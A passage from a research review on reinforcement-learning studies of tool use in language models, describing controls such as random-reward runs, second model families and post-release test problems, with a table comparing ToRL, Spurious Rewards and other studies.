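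- Repeat the run with random rewards. If correct rewards raise the call rate from 40% to 80% and random ones raise it to 60%, rewarding correctness accounts for only about half of the rise.
- Train a second model family with the same recipe. A habit that appears only in the family that already had it is probably elicited.
- Test on problems newer than the model. Otherwise, a higher score may come from recalling answers. AIME 2025 passes this test for Qwen2.5-Math but not for Qwen3-8B, which came out about two months after the competition.

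The random-reward run has to use the same training problems as the main run. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 general chat prompts, its MATH score barely rose and its AMC score fell. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Random rewards on 100 mathematics problems lowered the GSM8K accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the newer OLMo 3 from 86% to about 32%.

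Four of the main studies ran these controls as follows:

| Study | Starting rate | Eliciting prompt | Random reward | Second family | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Yes, 40% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Partly, early in training | Yes | No | No, only a newer Qwen model | Yes |
| Zhai and colleagues | Partly, variety of searches | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Spurious Rewards* | Yes, 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for accuracy only |

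ToRL's training prompt asked for programs, but ToRL didn't test how far prompting alone could take the model before reinforcement learning. R1-Searcher adds a second model family to the evidence on search, though it compares an instruction-tuned Llama with a base Qwen.

Shao and colleagues ran all five controls in *Spurious Rewards*, but their models had no interpreter. None of the three studies with a working tool included a random-reward run, so they can't show how much of the change in tool use depended on rewarding correct answers. Newer base models have been tested even less in this way. Clay and colleagues included Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models, but only on tasks without tools.
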